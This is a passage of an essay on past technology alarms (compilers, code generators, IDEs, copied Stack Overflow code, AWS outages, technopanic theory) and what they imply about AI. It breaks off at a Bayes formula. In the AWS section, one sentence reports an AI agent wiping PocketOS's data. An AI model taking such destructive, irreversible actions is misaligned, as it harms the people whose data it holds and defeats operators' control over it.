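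Even specialists in proving software correct often rely on an ordinary compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verification tool that would give unreliable results if Clang, LLVM's C compiler, mistranslated the program. The tool's developers accept this risk because Clang is well tested and their programs use only a simple, well-understood part of C.

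### Why the repairs worked

This work depended on three features of compilers that also affect whether AI-written code can be tested the same way. One is that the input has a fixed meaning. The methods stop working where C doesn't define one. Yang and colleagues mention a case at Google in which routine tidying of some code introduced an operation that the C standard leaves undefined, and the compiler removed a security check as a result. This was dangerous, but the standard allowed it, so the fault lay with the program.

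Compilers also give repeatable output. Another developer who runs the same version with the same settings on the same five lines gets the same wrong answer, and can tell whether a fix has worked. Wheeler's countermeasure also depends on repeatability, because two untampered compilations have to match exactly. Repeatable output can still be wrong, as it was when Ubuntu's GCC consistently treated 1 as greater than 255.

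Finally, people can usually reduce a compiler error to a small case and fix it for everyone. One of the LLVM bugs that Csmith found involved the condition "x is 0 or x is less than −3". LLVM shortened this to "x is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The shortcut is valid only if the first number is smaller than the second. LLVM did check for that, but it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293 on a 32-bit machine, so the check passed when it should have failed. Once a developer had corrected that comparison, the shortcut was safe in every program compiled with the new version.

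## Code generators and programming environments, 1980 to 2020

FORTRAN and its successors raised programmers' output so much that people spent the following decades looking for another tool that would do the same. Several candidates disappointed the firms that bought them. People who argue from the compiler's success seldom mention these tools, partly because hardly anyone remembers them.

### Development without programmers

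By the 1980s, people in the industry grouped programming languages into generations. Machine code was the first, assembly language the second, and languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL the third. Roger Clarke, an information systems consultant, describes a common belief that programmers wrote about the same number of lines a day in any language. If so, a language whose lines each did five times as much would make a programmer about five times as productive, and a fourth generation could repeat the gain.

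In a *fourth-generation language* (4GL), the user describes the result and leaves the steps to the system. To list overdue rental cars in COBOL, a programmer tells the machine to open a file, read a record, compare its return date with today's, print the record if the date has passed, and go on to the next one. In a 4GL, the whole program might be `LIST CARS WHERE DUE < TODAY`.

James Martin (1982), in *Application development without programmers*, promised that fourth-generation languages (4GLs) would transform business computing. In the preface, which Willison quotes in a blog post of the same title, Martin warned that many programmers would "instinctively resist" some of the new methods. Backus and Hopper said similar things about people who doubted compilers, but only after the compilers had worked, whereas Martin was explaining objections away in advance. A programmer who said that a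 4GL couldn't handle his firm's odd billing rules may have been protecting his job, but he may also have been right.

Fourth-generation languages succeeded at database queries and reports. Most databases still use SQL, which is usually counted as a fourth-generation language, and office staff now produce reports that once needed a programmer. But firms kept hiring programmers, who wrote most large systems in third-generation languages such as C and Java.

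### CASE tools on the shelf

*Computer-aided software engineering* (CASE) tools generated software from diagrams. An analyst at a car rental firm, for example, would draw boxes for customers, cars and bookings, join them with lines to show which customer had booked which car, and add the rules for each process. The tool checked the drawing for gaps and produced database tables and code from it. The most ambitious products, called integrated CASE, covered a project from requirements to testing.

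Many buyers of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools hardly used them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study which found that, a year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity. People often repeat the 70% figure, but Kemerer doesn't say who did the study or how many firms it covered. He also gives other evidence of low use, including a survey of 63 leading organisations in which only 24% were using CASE at all.

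Kemerer thought many firms gave up on new tools too early. A team's first project with a new tool usually goes worse than its last project with the old one, and managers who expect an immediate gain may drop the tool before it starts to help. This is a form of the early-failure argument in which the tool is immature and its users are also inexperienced.

The trade publication CASE Outlook told buyers to expect half their usual productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and 30% to 50% more after that. On those figures, a team loses three months' work in the first half-year and needs six to ten months of higher productivity after the first year to make it up. A manager who reviewed the tool after twelve months would see only the lost work.

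But a useless tool would look just as bad after twelve months. Estimates of how long a firm should wait ranged from about six months to more than two years. Firms had little hard evidence for choosing between them, since Iivari (1995) found that research on the effectiveness of CASE relied entirely on subjective impressions. Generating code from diagrams later became normal for some control software in cars and aircraft, but most business programmers never adopted it. For them, the second premise of the early-failure argument, that the tools improved until people could rely on them, is false.

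### Why the hard part remained

In December 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Its supporters hoped that people could write the specifications and computers could write the programs. Parnas had heard throughout his career that automatic programming would solve the problems of software.

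Parnas pointed out that the meaning of "automatic programming" kept changing. The oldest paper he knew on the subject, written by Saul Gorn in the 1940s, described what is now called an assembler, which would let programmers write a code such as CLA instead of punching holes in paper tape by hand. Later, people used the term for FORTRAN. Parnas called it a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

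He also saw a dilemma in writing only a specification. If it describes the steps, writing it is programming. If it describes only the result, he thought the generated program would usually be "woefully inefficient", and people make mistakes in specifications too. Database systems have since become good at working out efficient steps, so he was too pessimistic about database work. His main concern, though, was military systems with limited computing power and strict deadlines.

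Frederick Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, gave a more general reason for doubt. He divided programming into an *essential* part, working out the concepts behind a program, and an *accidental* part, expressing them in a language that a machine can run. Compilers had made the accidental part much easier, which left less of it for the next tool to remove.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code. A perfect code generator would cut it to 60 days, making it less than twice as fast. To make the project ten times faster, the generator would have to remove 90 days. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years.

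Fred Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build". For example, a car rental firm has to decide whether a customer owes a late fee if she leaves a car outside the closed office at 11 p.m. and the staff find it at 8 a.m. A code generator can't help until someone at the firm has made that decision. In *No Silver Bullet*, a set of notes on Brooks's essay, jtabb writes that Brooks accepted that automatic programming works for problems with few parameters and known solutions. That fits the success of fourth-generation languages (4GLs) at producing reports. Looking back, SKMurphy calls Brooks prescient, because programmers came to reuse more code but had no real breakthrough in productivity.

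Parnas and Brooks were right about the tools of their time, and neither was panicking. They doubted that the products would do what the sellers promised, as programmers in 1954 had doubted FORTRAN. Such doubts have therefore been sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and someone who knows only the FORTRAN story will think experts underestimate programming tools more often than they do.

### Two early AI systems for programming

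Some AI researchers tried to put knowledge about programming into the machine. Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, got two of these systems running again from old printouts and had Anthropic's Claude Code do most of the programming.

Herbert Simon wrote the first, the Heuristic Compiler, in 1961. He wanted to study what programming involves and said plainly that he wasn't offering a practical tool. One of his examples was a routine that puts the symbol "minus" in a storage cell called H5:

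1. The system compares H5 before and after, and finds that the symbol on top has to change.
2. It looks up an operator that deals with this sort of difference and finds REPLACE, which moves a symbol into H5 from a second cell.
3. The second cell doesn't contain "minus" yet, so the system now has a smaller difference to remove. It finds LOAD, which puts the symbol there.
4. No difference remains, so it writes out LOAD followed by REPLACE.

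For this kind of task, Simon's system could use only two operators, LOAD and REPLACE, or adapt an existing routine with a similar purpose. When Shrager and colleagues ran the recovered version, it failed on Simon's own example. The routine in that example had a second description, based on its purpose, and the system always tried that one first. It found no similar routine to adapt and stopped. After the team removed that description, the system produced the code Simon had published.

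By 1984, researchers at MIT had a working version of KBEmacs, which was meant as an assistant for programmers. It stored "cliches", standard pieces of program with gaps for the programmer to fill. To build a square-root routine, the programmer chose the cliche for successive approximation and told KBEmacs to start with a guess of 1. Each new guess was the average of the previous guess and the number divided by that guess, and the routine stopped once the guess squared was within 0.0001 of the number. For the square root of 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, about 1.4167 and about 1.4142.

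The whole job took seven commands, and the rebuilt system generated the same program as in 1984. But Shrager and colleagues have rerun only one of the six original test sequences, three of which failed in 1984.

The programmer still had to know how to find a square root, so KBEmacs mostly saved typing and routine detail. Richard Waters, one of its developers, wrote that it had only a few dozen cliches when a practical tool would need many hundreds, and that it had been "mothballed". Nobody had found a way to supply that much knowledge. More than thirty years later, language models acquired theirs from enormous amounts of existing code. Shrager and colleagues say that neither old system is a direct technical ancestor of these models.

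### What completion does to a programmer

IDEs fared much better than CASE tools. Wallich (1986) reported in *Software* that programming environments, long available to AI researchers and other specialists, began to reach ordinary industrial programmers in 1985. In the 1990s, IDEs began generating the standard opening lines of a program, according to BLOG@CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*. Programmers kept using IDEs, and critics worried about the effect on the programmers.

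Charles Petzold made the best-known complaint in *Does Visual Studio Rot the Mind?* (2005), a talk to a New York user group about Microsoft's IDE. He had written a leading book on Windows programming, so he knew well how to program without it. Visual Studio's completion feature, IntelliSense, works from the names a program has already defined. When a programmer types the name of an object followed by a full stop, it lists everything the program can do with that object. Petzold counted more than 60,000 such operations and properties in Microsoft's .NET Framework, far too many for anyone to memorise.

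Charles Petzold objected that IntelliSense, Visual Studio's code-completion tool, worked properly only if names were defined before he used them. This pushed him to write small parts first and to write each part from beginning to end. When he typed the undefined name "id" and a space, it inserted IDataGridColumnStyleEditingNotificationService, which he had never needed. He had also stopped trying to remember names, and scrolled through the list until something looked familiar. He thought IntelliSense made programmers faster but not better, and made their labour less valuable. He admitted that he was addicted to it and wouldn't turn it off.

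Petzold was also bothered by generated code. A programmer could draw a window with buttons on the screen, and Visual Studio would write the code for it. It named the buttons button1 and button2 and stored each one where the whole class could access it, which good programmers avoid. Petzold worried that beginners would take this code as a model. He wanted them to create ten evenly spaced buttons by writing a loop, which he considered programming, rather than by dragging each button into place, which he didn't.

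Some of the problems Petzold described were specific to Visual Studio. In *Does Eclipse Rot The Brain?*, chasethedevil replied that completion in Eclipse, a rival IDE, didn't force programmers to write the small parts first. Petzold's worry about memory is harder to dismiss, because it would apply to any good completion feature. But he measured nothing, and the replies were no more rigorous. The Microsoft blog post *Does Visual Studio make you stupid?* sympathised with him on the basis of one learner, Daniel, who could place buttons but couldn't combine procedures into a coherent program. The writer partly blamed Daniel's lack of interest.

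A fair test would teach two similar groups to program, one with code completion and one without, and then have both write a program in a plain text editor. Neither Petzold nor these two replies cite such a test, so his fear of lost skill, which coding assistants have since revived, can't count as a false alarm. Programmers' continued use of completion doesn't refute it either, because Petzold kept using it himself.

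### Copied code in Android apps

By the 2010s a stuck programmer could search Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and paste somebody else's code into his own program. Critics feared that people were copying code they didn't understand. In 2017 Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, tested this for security code in Android apps:

1. They collected the Android code snippets on the site that used security functions, such as encryption, and found 3,834 distinct ones.
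2. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand. They called a snippet insecure only if it was definitely vulnerable.
3. They used these labels to train a program that classified the full set, and it judged 1,161 snippets insecure. In its best trial it agreed with the reviewers on 246 of 272 snippets.
4. They reduced each snippet to a map of how its operations depended on one another, and searched for matching maps in 1,305,820 free apps from Google's store. This could find a copy even if someone had renamed the variables.

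The study found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 apps, or 15% of those it examined. A single snippet appeared in 180,388 of them. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, about 3.4% of all those examined, and some of these apps also contained the first snippet.

When a banking app connects to its bank, the bank's computer presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the app is supposed to check it. The widespread snippet replaced that check with an empty one that accepts any certificate. An attacker on the same network could then pose as the bank and read whatever the customer sent. The app would still connect to the real bank, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the fault. Insecure snippets turned up in 4,243 finance apps.

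Matching code doesn't prove who copied from whom. Most of the affected apps matched code in Stack Overflow questions, which the people asking may have pasted in from existing apps. Fischer and colleagues concede that both copies could also have come from a third source, but they think Stack Overflow is the likelier origin, partly because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. They also cite a laboratory study by Acar and colleagues, in which developers who used Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked best but was least secure, while less of the code written with Android's official documentation worked, though it was more secure.

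The fear about copied code was well founded, even if the 15% depends heavily on one snippet. Fischer and colleagues counted vulnerable apps, not attacks, so the damage is unknown. The people exposed were app users who had never heard of Stack Overflow. Warnings on the site don't seem to have helped. Stack Overflow users had commented that the most widespread snippet was unsafe, and insecure snippets with such warnings appeared in more apps than insecure snippets without them.

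## Cloud platforms and their outages, 2006 to 2025

In 2006, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened a storage service called S3 and began renting out servers through a service called EC2. A customer who moved to the cloud gave up more control than one who bought a code generator, because only Amazon could fix its machines when they broke.

Cloud platforms attracted firms largely because renting servers could save them money. *A View of Cloud Computing*, a 2010 article by computer scientists at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. A firm that owns its servers has to pay for all 500 around the clock, or 12,000 server-hours a day. If it rents only what it needs, it pays for 7,200. Renting is therefore cheaper as long as a rented hour costs less than about 1.7 times the price of an owned one. A growing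 firm could also get servers in minutes instead of weeks. Animoto, an online video service, went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days.

### The objections of 2008

Larry Ellison, who ran the database company Oracle, thought cloud computing was a fashion. CIO Insight's *Larry Ellison Sounds Off on Cloud Computing* (2008) records him telling financial analysts that talk of the cloud was "complete gibberish", since the industry had redefined the term to include everything it already did. According to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted in *Oracle CEO Ellison* (pbokelly, 2008), he also made the testable claim that Oracle wouldn't open any cloud centres "because the economics don't work".

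Ellison had a point about the word "cloud". CRN's *Larry Ellison Is Sick Of 'Cloud Computing' Hype* (2008) reports that in the same week, Oracle announced that customers could run some of its products in Amazon's cloud. But he was wrong about the economics. By 2014 he was calling the cloud an "inflection point" for Oracle, according to Clancy's *Ellison: Oracle already dominates cloud computing* (2014). In 2026 the British Treasury named Oracle as one of four technology providers critical to the country's financial system.

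Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected to the loss of control. Linux Magazine's *Richard Stallman* reports his warning that people who use web-based programs hand their information to outsiders and get locked into systems they can't change. He also expected these services to keep getting more expensive, a weaker point, since providers compete on price. He later stated his main objection more precisely in *Who does that server really serve?*, arguing that users can control a program someone else wrote, if its licence allows changes, but can never control a service someone else runs.

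Firms had more practical worries. In a 2008 survey of 244 executives by the market research company IDC, nearly 75% called security a serious concern, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Can business big or small really depend on the cloud*. More than 63% put performance and availability among their top three challenges. Even so, in a separate survey of 173 business and IT leaders that August, 58% expected the cloud to cause a radical shift in computing and only 18% called it a passing fad, according to CIO's *Cloud computing*.

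The worries soon proved justified for at least one service. The Linkup, an online storage company, closed on 8 August 2008 after losing access to as much as 45% of its customers' data. It told its 20,000 users to try a different site. The Linkup had stored the data with another company, Nirvanix, and the two companies blamed each other.

### Four failures at Amazon

AWS was a much bigger and better-run business than The Linkup, but it had large failures too. The table covers four of them. The durations come from AWS's own reports, except the 2011 figure, which comes from an outside timeline in InfoQ's *Amazon EC2 Outage Explained and Lessons Learned* (2011).

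| Start | First fault | Spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2008 | A few corrupted messages between servers | S3 in the United States and Europe | About 8 hours in the US, 6½ in Europe |
| 21 April 2011 | Traffic sent onto the wrong network | Storage in part of the Virginia region, with some effects across the region | Almost 4 days |
| 28 February 2017 | A mistyped command | S3 in Virginia and services that relied on it | About 4¼ hours |
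| 19 October 2025 | An empty address record | The DynamoDB database in Virginia, then many other services | About 14½ hours |

Whenever one S3 server contacted another, it first passed on information about which servers were working, in messages called "gossip", so that requests could avoid broken ones. On 20 July 2008, a handful of these messages contained a single wrong bit, a 0 in place of a 1 or the reverse. AWS's *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) explains that the messages were still readable but the information in them was false. Amazon protected customers' files with checksums, short codes calculated from the data that stop matching if the data changes, but it didn't protect the gossip this way. The servers therefore accepted the false information and spread it until they had little time for anything else.

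The engineers eventually stopped all communication between the servers, cleared their stored state and restarted them. Twitter users lost their profile pictures, and the photo site SmugMug couldn't offer any service (Computerworld, *Amazon S3 systems failure downs Web 2.0 sites*, 2008). AWS added checksums to the gossip messages, reduced the amount of gossip and made a full restart faster.

**April 2011.** AWS divides each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres in separate places, so that a failure in one zone shouldn't reach the others. The 2011 failure began in one Virginia zone, in the storage that EC2 servers use as their disks. AWS keeps several copies of each disk, or *volume*, on different machines. During an upgrade, someone sent the traffic between these machines onto a backup network that was too small for it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service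 Disruption* (2011) describes what followed:

1. Many machines lost contact with the ones that held their copies, and treated those as having failed.
2. When the network came back, they all looked for free space to make new copies at the same time, and the space ran out.
3. They kept searching. Customers couldn't use a volume while its machine was looking for space, so about 13% of the volumes in the zone froze.
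4. The flood of requests triggered a rare bug that crashed more machines, which then needed new copies of their data as well.
5. Requests also piled up in the system that managed volumes for the whole region, so customers in other zones had trouble creating new ones.

Staff had to move spare servers from elsewhere in the region by hand to make room. Of every 10,000 volumes in the zone, about 1,300 froze, and AWS could not restore 7 in a consistent state. Customers with separate backups could still recover an earlier version. AWS added spare capacity, made the machines wait longer between searches, fixed the bug and started separating the management system by zone.

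In February 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system meant to remove a few servers from S3 but entered part of the command wrongly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, this removed a much larger set, including many of the servers that kept the index of every stored object in the region. S3 could cope with losing some of these servers, but it lost so many that the index needed a full restart. AWS hadn't done one in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much since then that the restart took longer than expected.

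For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the individual entries on its status page because the program for updating them relied on S3. The outage also disrupted Slack, Trello and the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to IBTimes UK. AWS changed the command tool so that it removes servers more slowly and can't take any system below the minimum it needs. Railway made a similar change in 2026, delaying deletions after an AI agent wiped PocketOS's data.

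**October 2025.** Programs find DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, through the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS automates the updates. One program writes successive plans of which machines to list, and three copies of a second program apply them. On the night of 19 October, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two of the copies got in each other's way:

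1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into long delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting plans that were far out of date.
3. The slow copy finally applied its old plan on top of the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but no longer was.
4. The other copy deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry in the region.

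Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when separate processes run in an unlucky order. The rare bug of 2011 was also a race condition. Nothing could connect to DynamoDB through the empty entry, and the automation couldn't repair it, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then EC2 had lost its up-to-date record of which physical machines it could use. It tried to register them all again and became so overloaded that registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Servers that were already running kept going, but for hours customers couldn't start new ones, and some that did start had no working network connection. Automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service because the network around it wasn't ready. People calling firms that used Amazon's call-centre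 service heard busy tones or silence.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity health checks can remove at once and to add tests of how EC2 recovers.

### Reports, blame and credits

AWS published a detailed account of each failure, usually soon afterwards. Constellation Research's *Down Report* praised it for explaining the 2017 outage within about 48 hours. The developer Simon Willison called the 2008 report honest and informative, but also the world's longest way of saying "we turned it off and on again". Amazon wrote these accounts of its own mistakes, and they cover its machines in far more detail than its customers' losses. But it also disclosed that its status page depended on the service that was down, which a company concerned only with its reputation would probably have left out.

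The reports mostly attribute the outages to process. In 2017, AWS blamed the tool that allowed anyone to remove so much so quickly, rather than the person who mistyped the command. This is sensible because people will always mistype things, and changing the tool also protects against the next person's error. Compiler developers similarly keep a test for every bug they fix.

A compiler bug can often be reduced to a few lines, whereas these failures came from large systems interacting under unusual conditions. In 2008, 2011 and 2025, mechanisms meant to keep the service running helped to spread the damage. In 2008, gossip between servers was supposed to steer requests around broken ones, and in 2011, the search for space to store new copies was supposed to prevent data loss. After the 2011 outage, AWS said it would automate more of its network changes to prevent human error, but faulty automation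 caused the 2025 outage.

Customers got some money back, but not much. From October 2007 Amazon promised that S3 would be available 99.9% of the time each month. A customer who got less than 99% could claim a credit of 25% of the bill, according to Network Computing's *Amazon S3 Crash Raises Doubts Among Cloud Customers*, but had to ask by email. The July 2008 outage lasted eight hours, about 1.1% of the month, so a customer without service throughout would have qualified. The credit on a $100 bill was $25, even if the customer had lost thousands of dollars in sales. After an outage in 2011, AWS automatically gave affected customers a ten-day credit.

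AWS recommended that customers who couldn't tolerate an outage run their service in several zones. In 2011, many customers who had done this noticed little. Redundancy is very effective when failures are independent. If two zones are each down at random for nine hours a year, both will be down together for about half a minute a year on average. But if they share a component that fails for one hour a year, the service will be down for at least that hour, and adding a third zone won't help.

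DynamoDB's address record was a shared component of this kind. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in another region could still use those copies, but the regions weren't completely separate. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't use one common type of login to run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up those users in Virginia.

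### Whether the fears were baseless

Firms that worried about cloud outages in 2008 were right to expect them, but outages alone didn't justify keeping their own servers, which also fail, usually without making the news. *A View of Cloud Computing* lists outages at Amazon and Google in 2008 and states that "few enterprise IT infrastructures are as good". This is plausible, since a large provider can afford specialists and spare machines that most firms can't. But the article doesn't compare the outages with failure records from ordinary firms.

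It's also hard to say whether AWS became more reliable over time. The 2008 failure took down S3 on two continents, while the 2017 failure was limited to one region, which suggests that AWS had got better at containing faults. But four outages chosen because they were large can't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many hours of service the average customer lost each year, and AWS's reports describe only particular events. AWS probably fits the early-failure argument, since people rely on it, but these reports don't prove that it fails less often than it did.

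A more reliable service can still make the economy more fragile. Suppose 100 banks run their own computers, and each bank is down for 20 hours a year, at different times. A shopper whose card fails can usually pay with a card from another bank. If all the banks then move to one provider that is down for five hours a year, each bank has less downtime, but no card works during those five hours.

The best data on firms failing together come from the EU, where financial firms must report major computer incidents. They reported 3,383 in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026). Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports that about 29% originated in failures at outside providers and about a third affected more than one country. Two failures of shared infrastructure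 produced many of the reports: a February outage of TARGET, the payment system run by Europe's central banks, and the April blackout in Spain and Portugal.

These numbers confirm that shared dependence causes trouble, but they don't show that the problem is growing. This was the first annual report, so there was no earlier year to compare. Outside providers include many companies besides cloud platforms, and one failure at a large provider can appear many times in the count. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption.

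Stallman's warning about loss of control has held up better than Ellison's. In October 2025, customers with urgent work had to wait for Amazon's engineers, and for nearly three hours a faulty system blocked legitimate users from opening support cases. Most firms seem to have decided that the savings were worth this loss of control, though in an IDC (2016) survey 58% of respondents still listed it as a concern and 72% listed security. Firms could at least weigh the risk for themselves, unlike the callers who got a busy tone.

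### Supervising the providers

Financial regulators have treated this as *concentration risk*, the danger that many firms depend on the same few suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began applying in January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for computing services. Supervisors used these registers to work out which providers mattered most. They also considered how easily firms could replace each one, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

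On 18 November 2025, EU supervisors named 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). The supervisors can now demand information from these companies, investigate them and inspect their premises. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts about how much control this gives over American firms, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries (*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

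The British rules also took effect in January 2025, but they applied to no one for 18 months because the Treasury hadn't named any providers. In the meantime, the October outage affected many financial firms, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes. On 10 July 2026 the Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Bank of England and two other regulators began overseeing them three days later. The regulators can set and enforce rules only for services to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, so a hospital or shop that uses the same data centre gets no direct protection.

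EU and British regulators made a non-binding agreement in January 2026 to share information and coordinate their work. EU inspectors can visit a provider's British premises only if the provider consents and the British regulators don't object, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*.

Neither regime requires banks to rely less on the same suppliers, and both leave each bank responsible for its own arrangements. Inspectors may get a provider to fix a weakness before it causes an outage, but the next fault they miss will still hit many firms at once. *A View of Cloud Computing* argued in 2010 that the only plausible way to get very high availability was to use more than one provider. By February 2026, clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, were under pressure to do this (Alexander, 2026,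 *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). Using two providers is expensive because a firm has to make its software work on both platforms and keep both versions ready, even though it needs the second only when the first provider fails.

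## Whether past false alarms count as evidence about AI

Past alarms over new tools have a mixed record, so it isn't obvious why they should make anyone relax about AI. Firms that expected cloud outages in 2008 were right, as were the Yorkshire croppers about shearing frames, but the programmers who doubted FORTRAN's speed were wrong. People who find past alarms reassuring usually rely on a theory of panics, which holds that fears of new technology follow a pattern that has little to do with its actual danger.

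### From technopanics to coffee

In 1972 the sociologist Stanley Cohen described a *moral panic* as a time when a person, group or event comes to seem a threat to society's values, the media portray it in stereotypes, and editors, bishops and politicians oppose it. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) applied the idea to the internet and defined a *technopanic* as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and thought such panics led to unnecessary regulation.

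One of Thierer's examples is the argument that children shouldn't play violent video games because the games make them violent. He replies that the evidence for a link is disputed, that a violent child's upbringing may explain more, that children react differently, and that there are milder options than a ban. These objections are sensible, and none of them depends on past panics about radio or comic books.

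The history of panics is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Thierer's definition of a panic covers how strongly people react but not whether they are mistaken, so an intense response to a real danger would also qualify. He also says that panics depend on *threat inflation*, a term from foreign policy studies for elites creating more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Threat inflation does imply a mistake, but nobody can identify that mistake without first doing the disinterested analysis.

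Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, starts with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben, a psychologist, remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. She describes a cycle with four stages:

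1. *Panic creation.* A new technology spreads, and people connect it with some social change that already worries them.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians take up the worry for political gain and leave scientists to find the answer.
3. *Wheel reinvention.* Scientists have no general theory to build on, so they ask about the new technology much the same questions that others asked about the last one.
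4. *No progress, new panic.* The research comes too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology attracts everyone's attention.

Orben complains that psychologists waste effort by starting over with each new technology, and she wants research that can answer the questions sooner. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast episode from a Washington think tank, instead uses her work to reassure listeners. Its introduction refers to "generations of fear mongers" who blamed society's ills on everything from bicycles to email. But in the last stage Orben describes, people drop a fear because something newer has come along, often before anyone has settled whether the fear was justified. A list of forgotten panics will therefore include some that nobody ever showed to be false.

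Andreessen (2023) applied the theory to AI in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Guzman (2023) reports that he scorned the "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen argues that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and that such panics are irrational by nature because they inflate what may be a legitimate concern.

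Andreessen was more careful than some of the people who repeat his argument. *Why AI will save the world* (2023), bakingpixel's partial reprint of his essay, includes his admission that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes. He therefore needed another reason to group AI with the harmless cases. Part of his reason was that people own and control AI "like any other technology". This is the third premise of the false-alarm argument, and it is harder to accept for agents that choose their own actions.

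According to the blogger algon33, Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, compared fears of AI doom to old fears of coffee. The argument is that people once expected coffee to cause terrible trouble, and now everyone drinks it.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to an online thread that made the coffee comparison. He said he kept seeing such arguments and couldn't understand why intelligent people found them convincing. Taken literally, the argument is that one feared thing didn't happen, so another won't. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

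Alexander tried several more charitable readings. The coffee story might illustrate a general rule, such as that most technologies don't go wrong. But people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The rule might instead be that prophecies of doom never come true. He replied that many of these prophecies were of mass death rather than the end of the world, and that mass death does happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic. One of his readers reasonably objected that an opponent could say nobody had predicted these events very far ahead.

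The story may also be a plea for humility. Alexander had liked a similar argument when it supported his own side, in a story told by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI. In it, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. On reflection, Alexander thought a single case could refute only someone who was absolutely certain, and few people are. Someone who doubts that he will win the lottery, for example, needn't change his mind when somebody else wins.

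The story might also work as a reminder of other panics that came to nothing, such as the one over violent video games. But people ignored other dangers for too long, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone using either set of cases as a guide would have to show that it was the more typical one. Alexander described showing this as somewhere between something nobody has done and something impossible in principle.

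His last reading treats the false alarm about coffee as one small piece of evidence among many. How much it counts depends on how the speaker found it. If someone who wants Russia to win a war says that Russia has good tanks, a listener learns only that Russia is ahead in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects. Similarly, someone who goes looking for false alarms and finds coffee has shown only that there was at least one. A case drawn at random from all past worries would count for a little more.

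Alexander added in a footnote that the fear of coffee wasn't foolish. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he thinks coffee houses did help bring about revolutions in England and France.

The best defence of the coffee argument comes from reader comments on Astral Codex Ten. One reader considered the old complaint that the young are getting worse. If elders in every age say this, whatever the young are like, then the complaint is no evidence either way, and people need to measure something instead. The reader didn't endorse this reasoning, but it transfers easily to technology. If people raise the alarm about nearly everything new, an alarm about AI is weak evidence about AI. The coffee example is then needed only to show how easily alarms start, not to show that AI is safe. Another reader defended a related rule of thumb, that most threats announced by people who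 stand to gain from them don't materialise.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. It says how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. If D means that a technology is dangerous and A means that people raise an alarm about it, the rule is:

P(D given A) = P(A given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(A given D) × P(D) + P(A given not D) × P(not D)]

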